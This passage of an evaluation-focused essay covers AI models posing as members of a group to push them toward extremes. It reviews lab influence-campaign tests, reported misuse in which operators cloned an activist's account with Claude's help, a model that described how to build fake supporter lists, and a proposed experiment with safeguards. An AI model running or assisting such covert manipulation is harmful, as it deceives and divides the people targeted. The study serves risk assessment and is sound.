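The simulated target sometimes broke character and answered as an AI without feelings, time or money. This almost never happened early on but affected 6–8% of answers by the end of the resonance conversations. Removing those answers didn't change the overall pattern. Rewording the question about going to war did change the results, so the figures for violence depend partly on how the question's wording interacts with a model's safety training.

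Seckin and colleagues say their study isn't meant to show how vulnerable people are. They are more concerned about AI agents that act for people and share their opinions. If Nadia had an assistant that managed her donations, Rob might be able to influence the assistant without persuading Nadia. A language model is the right test subject for that risk.

### Running a whole influence campaign

Besides a good conversation, Rob's operator needs someone to create the account, keep it from being banned and decide whom to approach. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, introduced an evaluation of whether a model can do this work itself.

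The model runs a campaign on simulated social media platforms, where it can open accounts, post and track its results. The platforms sometimes ban its accounts or limit their activity. In the voter suppression scenario, the model must run a fake grassroots campaign that lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the domestic polarization scenario, it must find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each audience.

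The voter suppression scenario may be closer to Rob's case than the polarization scenario is. Rob is dividing a single group, while the polarization scenario concerns hostility between groups. A campaign that wants a candidate's supporters to stay at home has to reach those supporters, as the Internet Research Agency tried to do with its fake Black activists. But the score covers the whole campaign, so it can't show how much a model gained by posing as a supporter.

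Anthropic tested helpful-only versions of its models, which lack the usual training to refuse. Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the 70 criteria for voter suppression and 42.1% of the 70 for polarization, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps, and outside evaluators got similar results.

For the release of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic made the test harder and more realistic. Models could now read replies to their posts, for example, and the operator could change the campaign's goal halfway through. The company also replaced the percentages with a score out of 32, so the April results aren't comparable with later ones. Each figure below is the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty, again by helpful-only versions:

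| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. Its two scores were 5.5 and 5 points higher than Mythos 5's. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, lists a section on malicious influence campaigns, so Anthropic is still assessing this risk.

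### An inconclusive threshold

Anthropic has set two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships by itself, exploit people's trust and manipulate their beliefs over a long period without their noticing. This last requirement is a good description of what Rob is doing to Nadia.

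The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test was saturated, meaning that the model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer clearly distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. Second, Claude played the people on the platforms, whereas Tier 2 depends partly on effects on real people, such as whether they come to trust the model and whether their new beliefs last.

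Both reasons are sound, but they mean that the test can't rule out the ability either. It stopped being informative as soon as a model entered the range it was meant to identify. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic evaluation.

It is also unclear how meaningful the threshold is. Anthropic described the helpful-only Opus 5 as well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, although it scored 26.0 for polarization. Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points higher in that scenario. The 6-point gap in the voter suppression scenario may have mattered more to the overall judgement. The last few points could also be much harder to earn than the others, so a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 is slightly or far better than Opus 5 at dividing people.

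### What the released models refuse

Anthropic reports that the released, fully trained versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 refused these tasks. It says Mythos Preview met close to 0% of the criteria because it generally refused from the start.

The scenarios clearly violate the company's rules, however, which makes them relatively easy to recognise. A separate set of election tests includes less obvious requests. Anthropic found that, without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of harmful single requests and refused none of the harmless ones. It did less well in longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually escalated the request, responding appropriately 90% of the time. Opus 5 scored 91%, a difference within the margins of error.

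In one failure directly relevant to false allies, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept refusing but described how to build such a list, which Anthropic acknowledged could make the task easier. Opus 5 responded better to a similar request. Anthropic reports that when a user asked for reactions to a debate from several fictional people, Opus 5 declined and explained that the posts could serve as templates for fake grassroots activity.

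Rob's operator might not need to ask for anything suspicious. An honest campaigner could want help writing the same message, one that calls for the council leader's resignation and criticises members who favour a compromise. The false identity exists outside the text, so a model given only the request might have no reason to refuse. The operators who cloned an Iranian activist's account got Claude to help them, even though the released models refuse to run a whole campaign.

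### How simulated partisans differ from people

A simulated target is useful for measuring this risk only if it reacts to group membership roughly as a person would. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a related test by adapting Asch's conformity experiments for 12 open-weight models. Each model answered questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The tasks included comparing lines, recalling scientific facts and solving logic problems.

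The researchers sometimes told the model which group it and the other participants belonged to. They divided participants into AI systems and humans, into different families of models, or into a blue group and a green group that meant nothing. The table shows how often models gave up their own answer for the majority's wrong one, averaged over the three kinds of group. The last column gives the human results from the 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues:

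| Wrong majority | Models answering immediately | Models reasoning first | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group stated | 13.3% | 6.7% | 32% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 8.1% | 58% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% | 8% |

Like people, the models followed their own group more often than the other group, but the difference was only 9 percentage points, compared with 50 for people. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, group membership no longer made a statistically significant difference on average. A test on simulated targets could therefore miss much of what Rob gains by posing as a member, especially if the targets reason before they reply.

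Multiplying the simulated effect by a constant can't fix this, because the human effect also varies and was tiny in the dot experiment.

Soffer and colleagues found that the models' reactions also depended on the kind of group. The models were much less likely to follow a wrong majority from the other colour group (4.2%), but not significantly less likely when the other group was human (11.8%). They suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human. Either way, a simulated target could react to the word "human" for reasons unrelated to how Nadia sees her neighbours.

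Dissent produced an even bigger difference between models and people. Soffer and colleagues note that in Asch's early experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Among the models, a correct answer from a member of the majority's group barely changed conformity. When the wrong majority was the model's own group, a correct answer from an outsider raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. This increase largely disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

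This matters for within-group division because Nadia's group has moderates who might argue with Rob. A simulated group chat might give the moderates far too little influence, which would exaggerate the damage Rob could do. It could also understate the damage if the simulated members react too weakly to group membership. It isn't clear which error would be larger.

Giving a model a political identity creates another problem. Antelmi and colleagues asked six small models, including the Llama model from the radicalization experiment, to play a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models rated how likely they were to endorse 7,730 real tweets about the Russia-Ukraine war, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear or prejudice.

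The left-leaning and right-leaning users gave tweets without these techniques almost the same average rating, 3.36 and 3.43. They gave tweets with the techniques average ratings of 2.41 and 3.43. Changing the user's politics in the instructions therefore moved the average rating of the second group of tweets by about one point on a five-point scale. The corresponding gap for extracts from news articles was about half a point.

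Antelmi and colleagues had no ratings from people to compare these with, so we can't tell whether the models were reproducing a real political difference or a stereotype. The content of the tweets may also have appealed more to one side. If the difference is a stereotype, testing a false ally on simulated conservatives and liberals would partly measure that stereotype. The researchers also warn that endorsing a message isn't the same as being persuaded by it.

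They also mention a limitation from earlier work, that simulated people give more uniform answers than real ones. This could be a serious problem for a test of Rob's influence. He could succeed by making three or four members of the group furious, even if the average member is unmoved, and a simulation with too little variety might not include those people.

### Ranking models and estimating harm

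A simulated test can rank models correctly even if its numbers are badly wrong. Suppose three models move simulated targets by 6, 12 and 18 points but would move real people by 1, 2 and 3. The simulation exaggerates every effect by a factor of six but puts the models in the right order. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

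The ranking is reliable only if the same skills work on both simulated and real people. The second model might have gained most of its 12 points by mentioning large sums of money, which simulated targets then repeat when asked how much they would give. If it would move real people by only half a point, it belongs in last place. More simulated conversations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the targets would keep repeating the sums.

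The models also need to be tested on the same targets and scored the same way, on a scale with room at the top. Anthropic's results mostly meet these conditions up to Mythos 5.1, which clearly outscored the earlier models in both scenarios. The order of the others is less clear, since Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 at voter suppression and worse at polarization. If a future model scored 31, it would be hard to say how much more capable it was than Mythos 5.1.

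These scores cannot be converted into an amount of harm. To estimate how many friendships a campaign like Rob's would damage, we would need to know how many people would encounter the false member and believe the identity, how far their views would move, and how long the change would last. The campaign evaluation measures whether a model can carry out the work, and the radicalization experiment measures how far another model's answers move, but neither provides any of these quantities for people.

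For some skills, a low score can be more informative than a high one. If a model can't keep its accounts running on a simulated platform, it will probably struggle on a real one with stronger defences. A low score for persuading simulated targets is much less reassuring, because a simulated Nadia might ignore the group membership that makes the real Nadia trust Rob.

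## How an evaluation could test for same-side steering

None of the AI experiments on people had an apparent ally push supporters further, so none could compare that push with the same push from someone else. The design proposed below would make that comparison. It draws on what the earlier experiments got right and what they left out, but nobody has run it as a whole. A lab wouldn't have to start from nothing, because King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run studies with its method.

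### Who speaks, and which way they push

Researchers should recruit volunteers who already lean towards one side of an issue, such as whether their town should keep its outdoor pool, and include people from both sides. An argument for the pool then pushes some volunteers further in the direction they already lean and challenges others, so the result doesn't depend on one side having better material.

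The researchers record each volunteer's views and, a few days later, put the volunteer in a text chat with a language model posing as a person. They randomise two things about this speaker. The first is its apparent identity, which the profile shows as a member of the volunteer's own group, a member of the opposing group, or unaffiliated. The name, picture and posting history stay the same. Every speaker needs some history because, in Munger's Twitter experiment, a shared identity had no clear effect without a sign of status.

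The second is the direction of the argument, which has four versions:

- against the volunteer's view (close the pool)
- plain agreement (keep the pool open, as you say)
- further outward (refuse any cut in hours and demand that the council leader resign)
- against the group's own moderates (the members discussing shorter winter hours are letting everyone down)

Three identities and four directions make 12 kinds of conversation. The three versions that support the pool should use the same facts and be about the same length. Rathje and colleagues found that people became more extreme mostly because of one-sided facts, so if the outward version contained more facts than plain agreement, the researchers would be measuring the effect of the facts rather than the effect of the push.

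Two more groups complete the design. The first has no conversation and answers the same questions after the same interval, a comparison that Kim and colleagues' experiment lacked. The second talks with an in-group speaker who pushes outward, but a person writes the speaker's messages. The writers should reply live, with the same instructions and time limits as the model. A fixed text would be cheaper, but then any advantage for the model might come only from its ability to reply.

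Each question has its own comparison:

| Question | Compare | With |
|---|---|---|
| What does membership add to a push? | In-group speaker, further outward | Unaffiliated speaker, further outward |
| What does the push add to agreement? | In-group speaker, further outward | In-group speaker, plain agreement |
| What do attacks on moderates add? | In-group speaker, against moderates | In-group speaker, plain agreement |
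| How much does the whole conversation change people? | In-group speaker, further outward | No conversation |
| Does the model do better than a person? | In-group speaker, further outward | The same role, written by a person |

The comparison in the table's first row isolates the identity cue, and the one in the second row isolates the push. Neither shows whether they strengthen each other. People may like members of their own group and agree with them a little more whatever they argue. To find out whether membership gives extra force to a push in particular, researchers need the interaction, which is a difference between two differences:

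(I_push − N_push) − (I_agree − N_agree)

Suppose average support for refusing all compromise rises by 12 points after people talk with an in-group speaker who pushes for it, and by 8 points after they talk with an unaffiliated speaker who does the same. If the speaker only agrees with them, support rises by 5 points with an in-group speaker and 4 with an unaffiliated one. Membership therefore adds 4 points to the effect of pushing and 1 point to the effect of agreeing, so the interaction is 3 points. If the interaction were zero, a lab could measure the effects of membership and pushing in separate tests and add them.

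Some of the 12 conversations will seem odd. A member of the campaign to close the pool has no obvious reason to urge the pool's defenders to fight harder, so volunteers might suspect a trick. This limits what the out-group conversations can show, and it is one reason to make the unaffiliated speaker the main comparison. The other is that a gap between in-group and out-group speakers may come mostly from distrust of the out-group, as it seems to have in Cohen's experiment.

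After all the other questions, the researchers should ask volunteers who they thought they were talking to and what that person wanted. Some will have missed the profile, and others will have assumed that the unaffiliated speaker was a fellow member. The main analysis should still include all volunteers in the groups they were randomly assigned to. People who notice a profile differ from people who don't, so dropping those who missed it would undo the randomisation.

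A lab could also add a group that hears the outward push from a speaker openly labelled as an AI. Nearly all existing persuasion tests use such a speaker, so this group would make the results comparable with those tests and show how much they under- or overestimate the persuasiveness of a hidden AI.

### What to ask afterwards

The usual signed shift would miss much of what Rob does to Nadia. The proposal therefore measures several outcomes, most of them both before and after the conversation:

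| Outcome | Example for Nadia's group | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity | Agreement with a series of increasingly strong demands | A shift to a harder line |
| Certainty | How sure she is of each answer, from 0 to 100 | Confidence that grows while the answer stays put |
| Warmth towards each side | Thermometers for the campaign and for the council's supporters | Hostility to opponents, or cooling towards her own side |
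| Warmth towards moderates | A thermometer for members who favour shorter hours, and whether they should stay | Division within the group |
| A real choice | How to split a small payment | Willingness to act |
| Follow-up after a month | The same questions in what looks like a separate survey | Whether any of it lasts |

The researchers should report the thermometer rating for each side as well as the gap between the two ratings, because the gap can shrink while Nadia grows colder towards both sides.

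An evaluation could adapt the real choice from the DeepMind studies. Akbulut and colleagues let volunteers in the policy studies donate part of a bonus, in steps of 10%, to a non-profit that matched their final view. That measures commitment to a side but can't show a split within it. To show the split, volunteers could keep the money or divide it between two organisations that both want to save the pool, one willing to negotiate and the other opposed to any compromise. If an evening with Rob moves money from the negotiators to the hardliners, it has changed how people treat the moderates on their own side, even if total donations stay the same.

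With this many outcomes, one or two would probably look significant by chance. Before collecting data, the researchers should therefore name support for the harder line and warmth towards moderates as the two main outcomes, and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

Evaluators should also run the study in more than one country. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from India differed from those from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. American volunteers were also more likely than British ones to strengthen a policy view they already held. What it means to belong to a party or a campaign probably varies at least as much between countries.

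### Making room at the top of the scale

The ceiling on an ordinary scale hides effects on committed supporters and understates the difference between strong and weak persuaders. Suppose half the volunteers start at 70 out of 100 and half at 95. A model persuasive enough to move people 10 points raises the first half by 10 but the second by only 5, for an average of 7.5. A model half as persuasive raises everyone by 5. The stronger model therefore scores only 50% higher, even though it is twice as persuasive.

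The best remedy is to ask about stronger positions than the one each volunteer already holds. Researchers could write a series of increasingly strong demands, from "the pool should stay open" through "the group should refuse any cut in hours" to "the group should block the road". Before the conversation, they would find the weakest demand that the volunteer rejects, and afterwards they would ask about that demand and the stronger ones. They could then detect a shift even in someone who already agreed completely that the pool should stay open. Writing a good series takes a separate pilot study, because people have to agree roughly on which demands are stronger.

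A simpler option is to ask whether the group should demand less, the same, or much more than it does now, on a scale from −50 to +50. Everyone then starts near the middle and has room to move in either direction. But people may have different ideas of what the group demands now, so the researchers need to describe its position first.

An evaluation could also score movement as a share of the distance left to the top of the scale, so that moves from 60 to 80 and from 96 to 98 both count as half. This makes it possible to detect shifts among committed people, but someone's answer could easily vary by two points from one time to the next without any persuasion. Recruiting only people who start between 55 and 80 avoids the ceiling but excludes the most committed members, who are the people a false ally is most likely to meet. Restricting recruitment this way is therefore better as a check on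 the main result than as the main study.

Extended questions carry a small risk that someone who had never thought of blocking the road will start considering it because a questionnaire mentioned it. The comparison stays fair because the no-conversation group answers the same questions, but the researchers should leave out any act they wouldn't want to suggest.

### How many people it takes

Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points. They use the conventional 5% significance test and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of people in each of two groups is then

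n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power.

The smallest design that can measure the interaction between speaker and message has four cells, which pair an in-group or unaffiliated speaker with plain agreement or an outward push. It needs twice as many people per cell as a simple comparison, because the interaction uses four averages instead of two and each average adds its own chance error. That comes to about 2,180 people per cell, or 8,720 in total.

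A pre-test reduces this a great deal. Much of the variation between people afterwards was already there beforehand, and researchers can subtract the part that the earlier answers predict. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the original:

| Target | Without a pre-test | With a pre-test correlating at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-point difference between two groups | 1,090 per group | about 390 per group |
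| 3-point interaction in a two-by-two design | 2,180 per cell | about 785 per cell |
| Whole two-by-two design | 8,720 people | about 3,140 people |

Asking the same question before and after the chat makes the measurement more precise. The donation has no earlier version to compare against, so the study will probably measure it less precisely. Asking about the moderates in the pre-test might also draw participants' attention to them, but leaving a few days before the chat helps reduce this effect.

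Several things raise the required sample sizes again. Testing two main outcomes at 2.5% each, to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, raises the number of people needed per cell from 785 to about 950. Dropout also matters. About 82% of Kim and colleagues' participants answered the follow-up a month later, and at that rate a cell has to start with about 960 people to finish with 785. Answers a month apart will also correlate less strongly. If the correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the follow-up needs about 1,110 people per cell, or about 1,360 at the start. Detecting an effect half as large, 1.5 points, would quadruple all of these sample sizes.

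Running all 12 conversations and the two extra groups with 785 people each would take about 11,000 volunteers. That is a large study, but DeepMind's nine studies together were nearly as big. It would be sensible to start with the two-by-two design and the no-conversation group, which need about 3,900 people, and add the other conversations only if the results justify the cost.

For comparison, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 volunteers that informed the release of a real model. Of these, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points, or just under 4 with a good pre-test. If half the volunteers already leaned the model's way, the detectable differences among those supporters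 alone are about 9 and 5 points. These figures are only a rough guide because Google reported odds rather than points. But a test of that size could easily miss a 3-point effect on people who already agree, and it is far too small to measure an interaction.

The calculation also assumes that volunteers answer independently. Rob works in a group chat, where members influence each other, and several false members might sway the group more than one would. To test this, an evaluation would have to put volunteers in chats together and treat each chat as a unit. If five volunteers share each chat and their answers correlate at 0.1, the number of volunteers required rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, from 785 to about 1,100 per cell. Group chats are more realistic, but they belong in a later stage because they require more volunteers.

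### Protecting the volunteers

An experiment like this deliberately tries to make people more extreme and turn them against their allies. Akbulut and colleagues ruled out causing real harm and instead used small, low-stakes changes as an indicator of larger ones. King wrote in March 2026 that DeepMind was still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs. Many people's political loyalties are held this deeply, so the field has no settled practice for the most realistic version of the test. Each of the following protections makes the study safer, but most also make it less like Nadia's group chat.

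**Consent.** Volunteers can agree in advance that the study may hide or misstate some details until the end. The Zurich researchers did not ask Reddit users for this consent. People who have agreed to be misled may look for the deception, and this suspicion probably makes them less easily influenced by an AI posing as a member of their side. The few days between the consent form and the chat would help a little. The study would still tend to underestimate the effect, so a finding of real influence would be more informative than a finding of none.

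At the end of the study, the researchers have to tell every participant that the speaker was a language model, that its claim to be a member of their side was false, and that the researchers chose the direction of the argument. In the DeepMind studies, volunteers watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. Debriefing takes little away from the first study, but it makes later ones harder because people who have been through one will be warier in the next.

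Researchers could divide volunteers into teams that share out a small charity budget, and give each team an invented cautious faction and an invented bold one, so that nobody goes home angry with a real neighbour. But this protection probably reduces realism more than any other. In the dot experiment, where the researchers had also created the groups, answers matched an insider's only about two percentage points more often than an outsider's. A null result with invented groups would therefore be weak evidence about a campaign that people had worked in for years. If the invented groups caused no lasting trouble, a reasonable next step would be to use a real but minor local issue, with an invented faction of moderates so that no real person comes under attack.

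**Checking that the effects are gone.** People sometimes keep a belief after learning that its source was false, so the researchers should repeat the main questions after explaining the deception and compare the answers with those of the no-conversation group. The results should rule out a meaningful lasting difference, because a small study could easily find no significant difference even if one remained. With 785 people in each group and a good pre-test, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so an estimate below 1.5 would rule out a lasting difference of 3 points. Anyone who remained much colder towards the moderates could talk with a member of the research team.

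This check conflicts with the month-long follow-up. If the researchers explain everything on the day and succeed in undoing the effects, they can't learn how long the effects would have lasted. If they wait a month, volunteers spend that month believing something false and perhaps resenting people because of it. One compromise is to delay the explanation only for invented groups, which people leave behind when the study ends. With real groups, researchers should explain straight away and use the later survey to check for lingering harm. They then wouldn't learn how long the effect lasts in real groups, where it matters most.

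**Stopping rules.** Conversations should end if a volunteer becomes distressed or talks about hurting someone. This removes some of the strongest reactions from the data, so the researchers should count each stopped conversation as a separate outcome. The study also needs an independent monitor, who could, for example, look at the results after 200 people in the outward-push group and 200 in the no-conversation group. A gap of more than 3 points that remained after the explanation would be more than twice the expected chance error, and would be a good reason to pause. The monitor should stop the study only for harm, because stopping as soon as a persuasive effect appears would tend to exaggerate the effect.

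**Screening the model.** To measure what a determined operator could achieve, a lab would want to use a helpful-only version of its model, which lacks the usual refusals. Letting such a model talk freely to volunteers is risky, so a person or a second system should read each reply before it goes out. The delay of a few seconds hardly matters, because real people also take time to type. But if the worst replies are blocked, the study measures a milder persuader than an operator would have.

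**Limits on publication.** A study that identified the most effective way to split a group would help people who want to do that. The researchers can publish the design, questionnaires, analysis code and average effects while withholding the messages and any ranking of tactics. Outsiders then can't check whether the messages that plainly agreed and those that added the outward push differed only in the push. Giving vetted researchers access to the transcripts would solve most of that problem. DeepMind shared its own materials more openly, which is easier to justify for messages about fictional investment funds than for attacks on a group's moderates.

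An ethics board also has to weigh the protections together. With all of them in place, the study would be a mild test on wary people in groups they barely care about. It could still show whether claimed membership and a push strengthen each other's effects, but it would underestimate the harm.

### Which result matters for a release decision

The interaction shows whether ordinary tests miss something when they leave out the speaker's apparent side. A company deciding whether to release a model needs two other comparisons from the same study. The comparison with no conversation shows the total change in people, and the comparison with human writers shows how much of that change an operator could already get without the model. If a paid writer posing as a member did just as well, the model's contribution would be lower cost and greater scale.

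The company also needs to know whether the released model would attempt same-side steering when asked. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalization, and recorded whether they tried. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. However, outside testers working for Google gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts, on subjects that included radicalization and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The two tests may have used very different requests or definitions of harm. An appeal to throw out the moderates of a swimming pool campaign isn't overtly harmful by most definitions, so a test of willingness for Rob's case would need requests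 that look this ordinary.

### Google's threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), currently at version 3.1 from April 2026, sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. It includes a threshold, called a "critical capability level", for harmful manipulation. Google introduced this threshold in September 2025, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

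Google would compare a test result with an alert threshold, which it sets somewhat below the critical level to provide early warning. If a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses with internal and external experts how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google can also raise the alert threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Before the external release of a model that has reached the critical level, Google requires a safety case, which is a written argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the previous model, and its results were far below the alert threshold.

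The definition doesn't require people to disagree with the model at the start. If Rob persuades Nadia to reject a compromise she would have accepted the day before, he has changed a belief, and if she then votes to expel the moderates, he has changed her behaviour. Google's volunteers also included people who already leaned towards the model's position. So in principle the threshold covers influence on supporters.

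Three parts of the definition make it hard for same-side steering to qualify. People who already agree have less room to change "substantially", at least on the usual scales. Coldness towards moderates is a feeling, so it counts only once it changes a belief or an action. The harm must also be severe in scale, which would rule out the breakup of one campaign but perhaps not of thousands of small groups, though someone would have to add up the damage. In its April update, Google introduced a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. That tier covers weapons risks and risks from AI research and misaligned models but not, for now, manipulation.

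It is also unclear whether the threshold covers every way of using a model like this. King says it concerns direct interactions between people and AI. Nadia interacts directly with Rob, although she doesn't know he is an AI. If a person instead had the model draft each message and posted it by hand, Nadia would read the same words, but the case would look more like an influence campaign, which Akbulut and colleagues excluded from their study.

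Comparing AI-written text with human-written text fits this framework well, because Google intends "additional" harm to mean harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. For a false group member, the obvious baseline is a person doing the same thing. Google can also consider whether other companies' public models are as capable and less well protected. That is reasonable for judging one release, but several companies could each conclude that their own model adds little harm.

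### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess. It describes this risk as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly over several exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

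This fits Rob's case better than Google's definition does, because it includes hidden influence and applies whether or not the people affected agreed at the start. Scale is again the obstacle, since a group of 40 people is not a large population, and the members of a residents' campaign aren't high-stakes decision-makers. An operator who ran the same scheme in every town with a threatened pool might qualify.

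According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Code and the Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before release should also count manipulative attempts, partly because developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour in advance. Same-side steering is another reason to count attempts, because the usual outcome measures are weakest for people who already agree. A developer that relied on those measures could report little harm in good faith.

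A developer could use a study like the one proposed here as evidence in its risk assessment under the Code. Anthropic already covers harmful manipulation in its regulatory compliance framework, though not among the thresholds of its voluntary scaling policy, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of it.

### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. The highest persuasion threshold in the first version of its Preparedness Framework described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Rob might meet part of that description, since he gets Nadia to damage the campaign for the pool she wants to save. But he only needs to convince a few people who already trust him, so a model could be very good at this kind of steering and still be far from able to convince almost anyone.

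The second and current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, and persuasion isn't among them. OpenAI excluded it because it didn't fit the company's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI now deals with the risk in other ways, including rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework therefore has no threshold for same-side steering, however strong the result and whether or not the people affected agreed at the start.

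Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument unconvincing at the time. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this relieved the company of responsibility. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

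OpenAI's misuse investigators can see an operator creating false members of a group, which a test of a model's persuasiveness wouldn't reveal. OpenAI's ban on campaigning also applies however small the group is. But investigations begin after release, so the company can't use them to find out beforehand that a new model is much better than the last one at posing as a friend.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers security, monitoring and alignment but doesn't mention persuasion.

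The Code names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, so OpenAI has to consider it in the safety framework that the Code requires, even though the company's own framework leaves it out. In May 2026 OpenAI published the public summary of that safety framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Whether the assessment would detect someone like Rob depends on whom the company tests and what it asks them. OpenAI could report results separately for people who already agreed, and add a question about their own side's moderates, without any change to these documents.
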